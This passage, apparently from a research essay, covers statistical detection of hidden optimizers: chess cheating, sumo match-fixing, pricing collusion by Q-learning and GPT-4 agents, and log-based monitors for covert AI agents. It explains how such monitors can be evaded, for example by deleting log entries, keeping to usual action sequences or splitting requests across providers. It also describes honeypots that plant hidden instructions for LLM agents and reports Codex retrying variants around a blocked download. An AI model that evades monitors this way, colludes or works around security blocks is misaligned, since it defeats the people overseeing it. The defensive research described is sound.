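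Collecting more data doesn't correct an inaccurate baseline. If the true probability without an optimizer is 0.51 and the observer believes it is 0.5, the record will look exactly like the work of an optimizer with a small effect, and the apparent evidence for an optimizer will grow as the record gets longer. The observer should therefore also check outcomes that don't affect the goal, because a faulty baseline will usually produce a shift there too.

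### Chess players who use engines

Chess engines play much better than any human, so a player who secretly consults one during a game gains a large advantage. The suspected goal is to play the moves an engine recommends. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* describes an early attempt to prove this kind of cheating. Silvio Danailov accused the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik and published how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. These figures were weak evidence because nobody knew how long Fritz had run on each move or how many of Kramnik's moves were forced.

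Forced moves are the main innocent explanation for a player's moves matching an engine's. If an opponent takes a queen and there is only one sensible way to recapture, a beginner and an engine will both play it. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* describes an accusation that the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined. He confirmed that the player's moves had matched an engine's as often as the accuser claimed, but the number of matches was normal once he removed the forced moves.

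Regan later developed a statistical test that, as *Littlewood's Law* (2013) emphasizes, does not require observing the player. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025), he describes a two-stage version for arbiters. The first stage compares a player with others of the same rating. A player rated 1400 should match the engine's first choice on about 39% of moves, one rated 2100 on about 50%, and one rated 2800, about as high as ratings go, on about 61%. The test reports the result on a scale where 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5.

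This first stage only identifies players who deserve a closer look, because it averages over all kinds of positions. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 at this stage, five standard deviations above normal, but won only 4 of 9 points in the tournament, far fewer than someone getting moves from an engine should have won.

The second stage takes hours of computing per game and accounts for forced moves directly. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, the model uses the player's rating to assign a probability to every legal move in each position. A forced move gets a probability near 1, so playing it is no evidence of cheating. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the expected number of matches. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describes a second measure, the average amount by which the player's moves fall short of the engine's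 best. Regan reports that the full test most often shows that the player simply faced clearer positions than usual.

To calibrate this baseline, Regan ran millions of randomized trials with composite "Frankenstein Players" and corrected for the fact that a player's successive decisions aren't independent. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* adds that the predictions must hold for tens of thousands of performances by presumably honest players. If a few of them cheated, the baseline would be slightly too high and the test more lenient.

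Accusers can also mislead themselves by picking a run of moves that happens to match the engine's, or by counting a move as a match if the engine ranked it first at any point during its search. Regan's screening prevents this by running the engine in a fixed way and, by default, including every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

The full test reports a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a player exceeds expectations. Regan treats 2.5 as the minimum for strongly supporting other evidence, and 5 as enough to consider a judgement based on statistics alone. *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* gives 250 moves from nine games as a typical sample. If each move were an independent coin toss, a player rated 2100 would make 125 matches on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. A cheat who raised the match rate to 60% would make 150, for a z-score of 3.2. At that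 rate, a z-score of 5 would take about 625 moves, or more than 22 games.

A player who consulted an engine once per game would be much harder to catch. Over nine games, this would add only four or five moves that match the engine's, well within normal variation. The second measure might do better if those nine consultations prevented serious mistakes, but a careful cheat can still gain a lot and leave little evidence.

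The test also relies on the player's rating, which may be out of date. By Regan's figures, a player who is really 300 points stronger than their rating should match the engine's choice about 12 more times than expected in 250 moves, which gives a z-score of 1.5. That isn't enough to find anyone guilty of cheating after one tournament, but the excess would build up over several.

TIME describes how both sides used Regan's work after Magnus Carlsen accused Hans Niemann of cheating. Chess.com cited Regan in support of some of its claims about Niemann's online games, and Niemann cited Regan's analysis in a $100 million lawsuit. These uses are consistent because a z-score covers only the games used to calculate it, and its meaning depends on the base rate of cheating. Regan puts that rate at about 1 in 10,000 for in-person games and 1 in 50 for online games.

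### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Duggan and Levitt knew which sumo bouts a cheat would gain most from winning, though they had no engine to compare with. Each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. Most wins move him up about three places in the rankings, but the eighth moves him up about 11, because it turns a losing record into a winning one. Each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore stands to gain much more from winning his last bout than an opponent who already has eight wins would lose, so both could profit from fixing it.

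Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 sumo bouts between 1989 and 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers who needed a win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. Going back through the tournament, the excess fell to about 15 points on day 14 and 11 on day 13, and it disappeared by day 11. The estimates stayed almost the same when each bout was compared with other bouts between the same two wrestlers, so differences in skill can't explain them.

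About 106 bouts are enough to establish a shift from 50% to 75%. But someone who didn't know the eighth win mattered could have studied all 32,000 bouts without noticing anything, because every bout has one winner and one loser, so the overall win rate is always 50%.

The innocent explanation is effort. A wrestler who needs the win might simply fight harder, and that would put the extra wins in exactly the same place. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for effects that match-fixing would have and extra effort would not:

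- When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had won the crucial bout did worse than expected, by about 10 percentage points compared with their surrounding bouts. There was no such dip after a wrestler had lost the crucial bout. By the second meeting, results were back to normal.
- The excess wins vanished in three tournaments held when the media were covering allegations of match-fixing.
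- They also vanished when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had a reason not to lose.
- Wrestlers belong to training stables. If wrestlers from two stables did unusually well in crucial bouts against each other, a wrestler in another such bout between those stables was also more likely to win.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win had an excess of 26 points. Bouts involving a clean wrestler showed no significant excess.

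The dip at the next meeting is the most convincing of these, because it looks like repayment and is hard to explain by effort. The media result is also hard to explain by effort, since reporters give a wrestler no reason to try less hard, but it rests on only three tournaments. Duggan and Levitt estimate that the later losses repay about two-thirds of the excess wins. They suspect that cash made up the rest, but they couldn't confirm this from the records.

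If every excess win came from a fixed bout, about half of the crucial bouts on the last day were fixed, because fixing a bout raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The statistics are strong evidence that wrestlers were fixing bouts, but only weak evidence that any particular bout was fixed.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Many firms now let software set their prices. If rival programs all charge high prices, they may have learned to collude, which to economists means that each seller keeps its price up because a cut would bring retaliation. Alternatively, the programs may have failed to learn that undercutting each other would be more profitable.

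*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps updating an estimate of each action's value in each situation. Two programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices, remembering only the prices from the previous period. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. After training, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods, their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

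Calvano and colleagues tested the innocent explanation, that the programs had failed to learn competitive pricing, by removing the conditions collusion needs. A program without memory can't punish a price cut, and punishment doesn't deter a program that gives no weight to future profit. Without memory, the extra profit almost disappeared. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced it from over 80% to 16%, although it rose slightly at even lower values, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict. The programs could therefore learn competitive pricing, and generally did when collusion couldn't be profitable.

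They also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs' prices fell even lower before recovering, which is hard to explain if the prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

Some programs do settle on high prices because they fail to learn, not because they collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, tested programs that started with unrealistically high profit estimates for every price and tried other prices only when profits fell short of those estimates. These programs settled on high prices even without memory, which collusion requires. Under the same conditions, programs that explored at random priced competitively. An observer couldn't have distinguished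 failed learning from collusion by the final prices alone, but could have done so by forcing price cuts, because only the colluding programs punished them.

Lambin and Epivent (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward-punishment schemes*, object that price rises also set off price wars, though a seller trying to keep prices high has no obvious reason to punish a rise. Some programs settled on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and punished any departure from them. Lambin argues elsewhere that both the high prices and the apparent punishments come from programs learning at the same time, and that neither is genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues (2023) reply that standard punishment strategies also react to price rises, but admit it is puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error.

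The objection seems partly right. The forced cuts show that undercutting wouldn't be profitable, so prices aren't high just because the programs missed a chance to profit by undercutting. But a reaction that also occurs where it doesn't serve the suspected goal is weaker evidence that its purpose is to keep prices high. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learning programs use a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice that worked and changes one that didn't. As with the thermostat, this mechanical rule is about as simple as the goal.

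### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without first training for hundreds of thousands of periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit and had them compete for 300 periods. In 42 runs, the agents consistently charged more than the competitive price. Incompetence is a less likely explanation because the researchers chose GPT-4 for doing best in a test where it was the only seller. The agents charged less when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

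An agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a one-dollar cut by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 10 cents in the next period. Under the other instructions, the cut was only 2 cents, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with punishment, but the response is mild, and an ordinary competitive seller would also respond to a rival's price cut.

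Fish and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment. The agents wrote plans for themselves after each period, so the researchers could return a run to an earlier point and replace an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Worry about price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices. An outside observer couldn't do this experiment, because it requires resetting the market and rewriting the agent's plan.

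In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They first checked that the agents could find both the monopoly price and the competitive price to within 5%. Two agents told to value future profits then charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two told to value only immediate profits charged almost exactly the competitive price. This contrast is more informative than the 22% itself, because agents with the same abilities raised prices only when collusion could be profitable.

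Some differences between the agents weakened the effect. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when only one agent valued the future, and 7% above it when one had less access to past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. The pattern was less regular with more agents. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

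A regulator usually has only market records and can't change what the sellers remember or value. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. This is the pattern we would expect from collusion, since an algorithm can't collude with a rival that keeps undercutting it. But Calvano and colleagues point out that studies of real markets usually can't identify the mechanism behind high prices.

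*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes auditing each seller's own records instead. The auditor estimates the seller's *calibrated regret*, which is how much more it would have earned if, each time it charged a given price, it had charged the best alternative. Regret is low for a seller that competes well and high for one that keeps its price up when a cut would earn more. Sales records don't show how many people would have bought at other prices, so the pricing software has to collect extra data to demonstrate that its regret is low. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) improves the estimate by calculating the lowest upper limit on regret that the records can support. A seller whose software had failed to learn would also have high regret, so the audit can clear a competitive seller but can't distinguish collusion from incompetence.

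## Finding unusual behaviour in logs

The tests for chess, sumo and prices all start from a suspected goal. The owner of the abandoned website may not suspect any particular goal, and may have only the server's records from before the new edits began. The owner can still compare recent activity with those records to see whether it is unusual. Security researchers have worked on this problem since about 1980, mostly to catch human intruders.

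### What a log holds

A log is a list of events that software writes down as it runs. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of cloud software that records "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" while deleting a virtual machine. *DeepLog* splits each entry into its fixed wording, which identifies the kind of event, and its changing values, such as the 0.61 seconds. Many entries also include an identifier, such as the virtual machine's number, which lets an observer group them into sessions.

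For an AI agent, the main events are tool calls. Each log entry gives the tool's name, what the agent sent to it and what came back. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) collects these entries at the gateway between an agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

DeepLog assumes that an attacker can't alter the log. A covert agent with control of the machine could break this assumption by deleting the entries that its actions produced.

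### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden patterns, such as ten failed logins in a minute. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains that such rules detect known attacks quickly but have difficulty with new ones. In tests for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. A more general rule catches more variants of an attack but also produces more false alarms.

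Rules for spotting AI agents can also flag ordinary programs. An agent typically stays connected to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested two rules based on such behaviour on a Windows computer. Both flagged every "behavioural twin", a program identical to an agent except that it connected to a service with no AI. Canale and Soulis avoided these false alarms by also checking which service the program connected to.

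### Profiles of a user or machine

An observer can measure what is usual for a particular user or machine and flag large departures, instead of listing forbidden behaviour. Suppose the abandoned website averaged one edit a week. If edits were independent of each other, five or more would occur in about one week in 270, so a week with five would be worth checking. But real edits come in bursts, because a visitor who corrects one page often corrects several. A profile based on independent edits would therefore raise far too many alarms.

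Profiles usually rely on counts or averages, which discard the order of events. One of the older methods that Du and colleagues tested counts how often each kind of entry appears in a session. It raised few false alarms but missed 5,400 of 15,200 abnormal sessions.

Averaging can also hide a single strange step among many normal ones. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, converted each step of an AI agent's plan into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and applied three standard methods for finding outliers. Two of the methods had F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.55, where F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalies found. Both did worse than flagging every plan, which would have scored about 0.63.

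### Scoring each event

A sequence model keeps the order of events. It learns from normal logs to predict each event from the ones before it, and its predictions give an *anomaly score*, which measures how unlikely an event is under a model of normal activity:

anomaly score = −log₂ P(event | preceding events)

Like optimization power, the score is in bits.

The probabilities can come from counting. Suppose an AI agent has ten kinds of action, and its normal logs contain 90 actions that came right after a search. Of these, 79 were edits and none were deletions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, add one to the count for each kind of action, as Orseau and colleagues do for devices. An edit after a search then has a probability of 80/100 and scores 0.3 bits, while a deletion has a probability of 1/100 and scores 6.6 bits.

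Adding up the scores for a whole session would be misleading because the total grows with the session's length. Cho and colleagues' model averaged 0.93 bits per step across five sets of agent records, so an ordinary session of 100 steps would total about 93 bits. Every long session is improbable in its exact details, just as every long sequence of coin tosses is. Cho and colleagues therefore use measures such as the average score per step and the highest single score.

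DeepLog, an influential early system, used a neural network to predict each log entry from the previous ten. Du and colleagues trained it on 4,855 normal sessions from the logs of a file storage system running on more than 200 machines, then tested it on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal sessions. It raised 833 false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, and missed 619 abnormal sessions, or 4.1%. A much simpler model that used only the previous entry did nearly as well, with 1,360 false alarms and 739 misses.

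DeepLog accepted a log entry if its kind was among the nine, out of 29, with the highest predicted probabilities. It set no limit on the anomaly score, so it would accept an entry with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000 (a score of 13.3 bits) if that kind ranked ninth.

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of later research, finds that most detectors that use language models still divide the log into sessions or time windows, represent each one in a form a model can use, and compute a score or label. Some have a language model judge the log directly. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested this on login records, and the best model found 88.2% of the anomalies.

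### Detectors for the records of AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have built detectors specifically for AI agents. Normal behaviour is harder to define for an agent than for a file system because, as *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) points out, agents don't behave the same way every time.

TraceAegis learns the order in which an agent normally uses its tools, and under what conditions it uses them. For example, a clinic's agent should send a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic's agent and a car maker's purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal records for each. Its best configuration for the clinic found 96.3% of the abnormal records, and the published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. At a technology company, TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 attacks that testers had designed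 to disrupt an agent's sequence of actions. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before running the checks that the report was supposed to describe.

Advani's Trajectory Guard checks whether a plan fits the agent's task and whether its steps form a sensible sequence. It found 91% of the anomalies in its main test, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. But Advani created these anomalies by asking GPT-5 to insert steps that didn't belong, such as a search for new apps in the middle of changing a phone contract. An agent with a covert goal would have reason to choose steps that fitted in better.

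The contents of tool calls can matter more than their pattern. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on labelled examples of normal and attacked sessions. Detectors given only the tools an agent used, the length of the responses and a numerical code for each request did little better than chance. A detector given the text of the requests and responses found 93% of attacks on one dataset with 7% false alarms, but only 64% on another with 27% false alarms. Most of the attacks in the first dataset changed what the agent sent or received without changing which tools it used.

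Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors exaggerates their accuracy. If the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, a detector can learn which tools go with which task instead of how to recognize attacks. Zavrak measured the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The detector that couldn't read the contents scored 0.90 when the training and test data shared tasks, but only 0.64 when they didn't.

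A language model can also audit each action. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that this method found 81.5% of unsafe records with 11.8% false alarms. A second version used simple rules to decide which actions to audit, and tuned the rules and the auditor's instructions together. This reduced false alarms to 5.9% and text processed by more than two-thirds, but detection fell to 72.8%.

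Cho and colleagues use their scores to predict when an agent will fail at its task. On one of their datasets, of agents fixing software, 84.3% of runs failed. Their monitor caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score.

### Unusual is not the same as purposeful

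An anomaly score measures how far behaviour departs from a baseline of usual behaviour. It uses no target, so it doesn't measure whether the behaviour is directed toward anything.

Suppose the robot on the grid has crossed to its charger every day for a month, and an observer trains a sequence model on its moves. Each move toward the charger will then score close to zero, even though these moves are the best evidence that the robot has a goal. If someone moves the charger, the robot's new route will score high, although its goal is the same. Spinning in circles because of a fault will also score high, even though it serves no goal.

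Harmless activity can set off alarms because it is new. A new employee, a software update or an unfamiliar but legitimate task can look more unusual in the logs than a careful intruder.

If a covert agent had been editing the website the whole time the observer was collecting training data, the model would treat its edits as normal. Axelsson notes that an attacker can also teach a detector to accept illegitimate activity, for example by introducing it gradually. DeepLog updates its model when operators report false alarms, so an operator who mistook a covert agent's work for a harmless change would train the model to ignore that work.

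The pattern of actions may not reveal which AI model is acting. Cho and colleagues built one model of normal behaviour from the records of four language models doing customer service tasks, and every step all four took fitted it. They conclude that the agents' tools, tasks and instructions shaped these patterns more than the choice of language model did. They acknowledge that an adversary could pass their check by keeping to the usual pairs of consecutive actions.

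An observer can do better with examples of the behaviour they are looking for. They can train one model on normal sessions and another on suspicious ones, then subtract a session's total score under the second model from its total under the first to get the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. However, an observer who suspects no particular goal usually has no such examples.

### Why most alerts can be false

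Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 involves a covert AI agent, and that a detector flags 99% of covert sessions and 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million sessions:

- 100 are covert, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the alert's likelihood ratio of 99 is too small to overcome prior odds of 9,999 to 1 against.

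Axelsson uses the same numbers for a medical test and then applies the reasoning to computer intrusions. Suppose a small network produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, so that 2 entries in 100,000 come from an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every intrusive entry, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At that false alarm rate, 58% of alerts would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of the intrusive entries, so reducing false alarms matters much more than catching every intrusion.

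The table shows the same calculation for published detectors, assuming that 1 session in 10,000 is covert and that covert sessions are as easy to detect as the anomalies in each test. The second assumption is probably optimistic.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, file storage system (Du and colleagues) | 95.9% | 0.15% | 1 in 17 |
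| TraceAegis, clinic agent (Liu and colleagues) | 96.3% | about 3% | 1 in 350 |
| Trajectory Guard, inserted steps (Advani) | 91% | about 5% | 1 in 550 |
| Tool-call contents, easier dataset (Zavrak) | 93% | 7% | 1 in 770 |
| Tool-call contents, harder dataset (Zavrak) | 64% | 27% | 1 in 4,300 |
| Language model auditing every action (*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*) | 81.5% | 11.8% | 1 in 1,450 |

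DeepLog does best because its false alarm rate is by far the lowest, but it had the easier job of monitoring a file system.

People soon stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false.

If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flagged a session, the chance that the session was covert would rise from 1% to about 50%. This works only if the tests make different mistakes. Two detectors that both react to unfamiliar software will raise the same false alarms, so their agreement adds little evidence. Collecting more observations from the same source also helps, as it does with chess players, but only if the baseline is accurate.

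### Coding agents that resemble intruders

Ordinary AI agents are now setting off alarms that security companies designed for human attackers. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, July 2026) covers a week in June on Windows computers where coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered the security company's rules. Some of these rules block an action, while others silently record it. The table gives the largest categories by number of different machines.

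| Type of behaviour | Share of blocking alerts | Type of behaviour | Share of silent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessing passwords and other credentials | 56.2% | Evading detection | 38.5% |
| Running suspicious code | 28.8% | Communicating with a remote controller | 34.0% |

These percentages show which rules the agents triggered, not how often agents trigger rules, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

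The most common credential alert came from a rule against decrypting the passwords and other private data that a browser stores. In one case, Claude Code set it off while using an add-on for controlling a web browser. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly harmless, but that blocking it was correct. Another rule, more than five years old, detects a kind of formatting that attackers use to disguise commands. Coding agents now produce similar formatting by themselves.

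In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a different Windows tool, which the software also blocked. According to Sophos, changing methods like this used to be a sign of an active attacker rather than a simple script.

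Codex's behaviour is good evidence of a goal because it kept trying different ways to get the same result when something got in its way. The alerts were false alarms about an intruder, but an observer looking for unknown AI agents might have wanted to see them. That observer would still have needed to find out whether someone had authorized the agent.

Sophos says the shift isn't large yet. It plans to adjust some rules to allow for known agents and leave others unchanged, since decrypting passwords is risky whoever does it. A malicious agent could imitate the behaviour that each exception allows.

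### Why AI attackers may be harder to detect

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a May report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe three difficulties in detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

One difficulty in detecting AI agents from logs is that their behaviour can vary. Fixed rules work only if an attack resembles an earlier one, but an agent can write new code for each target. In 2025, Google found malware that instructed the language model Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. Profiles of normal behaviour may also become less effective. Human attackers tend to develop habits that defenders can learn, whereas an agent could keep changing its methods, stay below the level that triggers an alarm, and use the same tools as an organization's authorized agents.

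Attackers can also divide their activity among several AI providers, so that each provider sees only requests that look harmless by themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which two language models combined succeeded in writing malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. Attackers have already combined models from different companies in real operations, including one against the Mexican government. If they run an openly available model on their own computers, no provider sees the requests.

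Companies that pool their records could find a pattern that none of them would notice alone, just as pooling could reveal an optimizer spread across 1,000 websites. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange for sharing such records, along with other measures such as decoy systems that attract AI attackers.

The third difficulty is scale. Sophisticated attacks used to require skilled people, which limited how many could happen at once. Agents could attack many organizations at the same time, producing so many serious alerts that security teams can't investigate them all. Existing arrangements for sharing warnings often cover only one industry or country, so they may not work well against attacks that cross those boundaries.

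Much of this is a forecast. If covert sessions became more common, a larger share of alerts would be real. If 1 session in 100 were covert instead of 1 in 10,000, half the alerts from the detector with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would be real. But the number of authorized agents is also growing, and if many of them behave like the ones Sophos observed, the false alarm rate will rise.

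## Telling AI agents from people and ordinary software

Once the website's owner knows that the new edits to the abandoned site are unusual, they still have to work out whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent is making them. Evidence can bear on whether the actor is *autonomous* (acts without a person directing each step), whether it uses a language model, and whether it pursues a goal. An autonomous actor need not have the other two properties. A nightly backup script is autonomous, but it uses no language model, and a simple rule predicts its behavior as well as any goal would. When someone pastes a chatbot's text into a page, a language model is involved, but a person still directs every edit. A covert AI agent would probably have all three properties, but most tests detect only one of them.

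### Timing on Moltbook

One clue is the timing of an actor's actions. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and declaring hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated how much of this came from people telling their agents what to post. There was reason to suspect human involvement, because the security company Wiz had found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media had found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

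Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent on a regular cycle, every four hours or more on Moltbook, to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, while a person might prompt one at any time. To measure regularity, Li used the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between an account's posts:

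coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.4. An account that posts at completely random times scores close to 1 over a long record.

Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% mixed.

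The "autonomous" label is unreliable for accounts with only five posts. An account that posted five times at random moments would score below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which of two common standard deviation formulas Li used.

Li also looked for other signs of human involvement, such as advertising in the posts and the kind of Twitter account that owned each agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that these signs capture different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but then nothing in the content confirms that irregular timing comes from people. Li also had no accounts already known to be autonomous or human-prompted on which to test the method.

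Regular timing is hard to interpret, as the comments show. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, posting almost all of those comments on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this precision as evidence of a script under one person's control, although similar precision in posts counts as evidence of autonomy. Both interpretations can be right, because a script can run without step-by-step direction and still serve a purpose a person chose.

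Li's best-known conclusion is that none of six viral topics, including the religion and the manifestos, clearly began with an autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the accounts that started them by timing, three as irregular and one as mixed. If 15.3% of accounts look autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none that look autonomous about half the time.

Li also cites as evidence that these topics became less common after the forum shut down and restarted, when people had to reconnect their agents. Hostility to humanity fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. However, the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the forum's suggestions for posts, declined more than three of the four topics that Li attributes to people. A decline after the restart is therefore not a reliable sign of human prompting.

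### Using the shutdown as a check

Li uses the same shutdown as the main check on the timing method. The forum went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. When it returned on 3 February, the agents' old logins no longer worked, so people had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts have people behind them.

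The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% of accounts that Li classifies as human-influenced elsewhere. It may come from an earlier analysis of ten days of data, since Li mentions that the longer period raised the human-influenced share. Using 54.8% instead reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

A bigger problem is that the outage makes accounts look irregular. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second, so the 44-hour gap apparently stayed in the data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days before the outage and three days after it would score about 1.3, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Many of the accounts that posted soon after the restart had presumably been active before the outage, so their records would include the gap. The 37,130 agents that first posted later in the study did not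 have it. The high share of irregular accounts in the first six hours could therefore be partly or even mostly due to how Li calculated the scores.

After the reset, owners also had to act to bring back every agent, including those that normally ran by themselves. How soon an agent came back depended on how soon its owner noticed the problem, so the timing of its return is weak evidence of who had been writing its posts. Li is inconsistent about whether every agent needed human action. To explain why 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous in the days after the restart, Li says that regular agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before people did.

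Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li's timestamps for it, from 31 January to 3 February, are 68 hours apart. Elsewhere Li gives a start date of 1 February, which would fit the 44-hour figure, but Li also counts 101 comments on 2 February, when the forum was supposedly offline.

At best, the method detects autonomy, and only on a platform where the observer knows that agents wake on a schedule. It can't tell a language model from a simple script with a timer, which would also score close to zero. It can't detect a goal either, because an agent that posted whenever doing so would help it achieve something would have irregular timing, and the method would attribute its posts to a person.

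### Decoys for language models

A *honeypot* is a decoy, such as a fake server or password, that has no legitimate users, so anyone who accesses it is suspect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the idea to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Honeypots avoid most of the false alarms that legitimate users cause, but an ordinary honeypot can't distinguish an AI agent from the scripts that constantly scan the internet for weak servers.

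*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that can tell AI agents from people and ordinary software. Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, made the servers seem easy to break into and hid instructions to language models in the welcome message, some files and the output of common commands. One instruction was to run a made-up command, "cat8193", before doing anything else. Another was to add the name of the first US president to the command. An ordinary script wouldn't understand either instruction.

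A person could follow the hidden instructions too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured how quickly each visitor responded. In their tests, agents based on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary scripts were as fast as the agents, so speed only helps rule out people. Reworr and Volkov call a visitor that follows the instructions a "potential" agent, or a "confirmed" one if it also responds quickly. In one early session, a visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so they suspected it was a person.

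The table shows how the project's counts have grown. They come from the forum post *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the original paper, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the report by Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

| Period | Attempts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months, earlier count | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 | *Hunting for AI Hackers* |
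| First three months, later count | 8,130,731 | 8 | no total given | Reworr and Volkov |
| To December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | Palisade Research |
| To early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |

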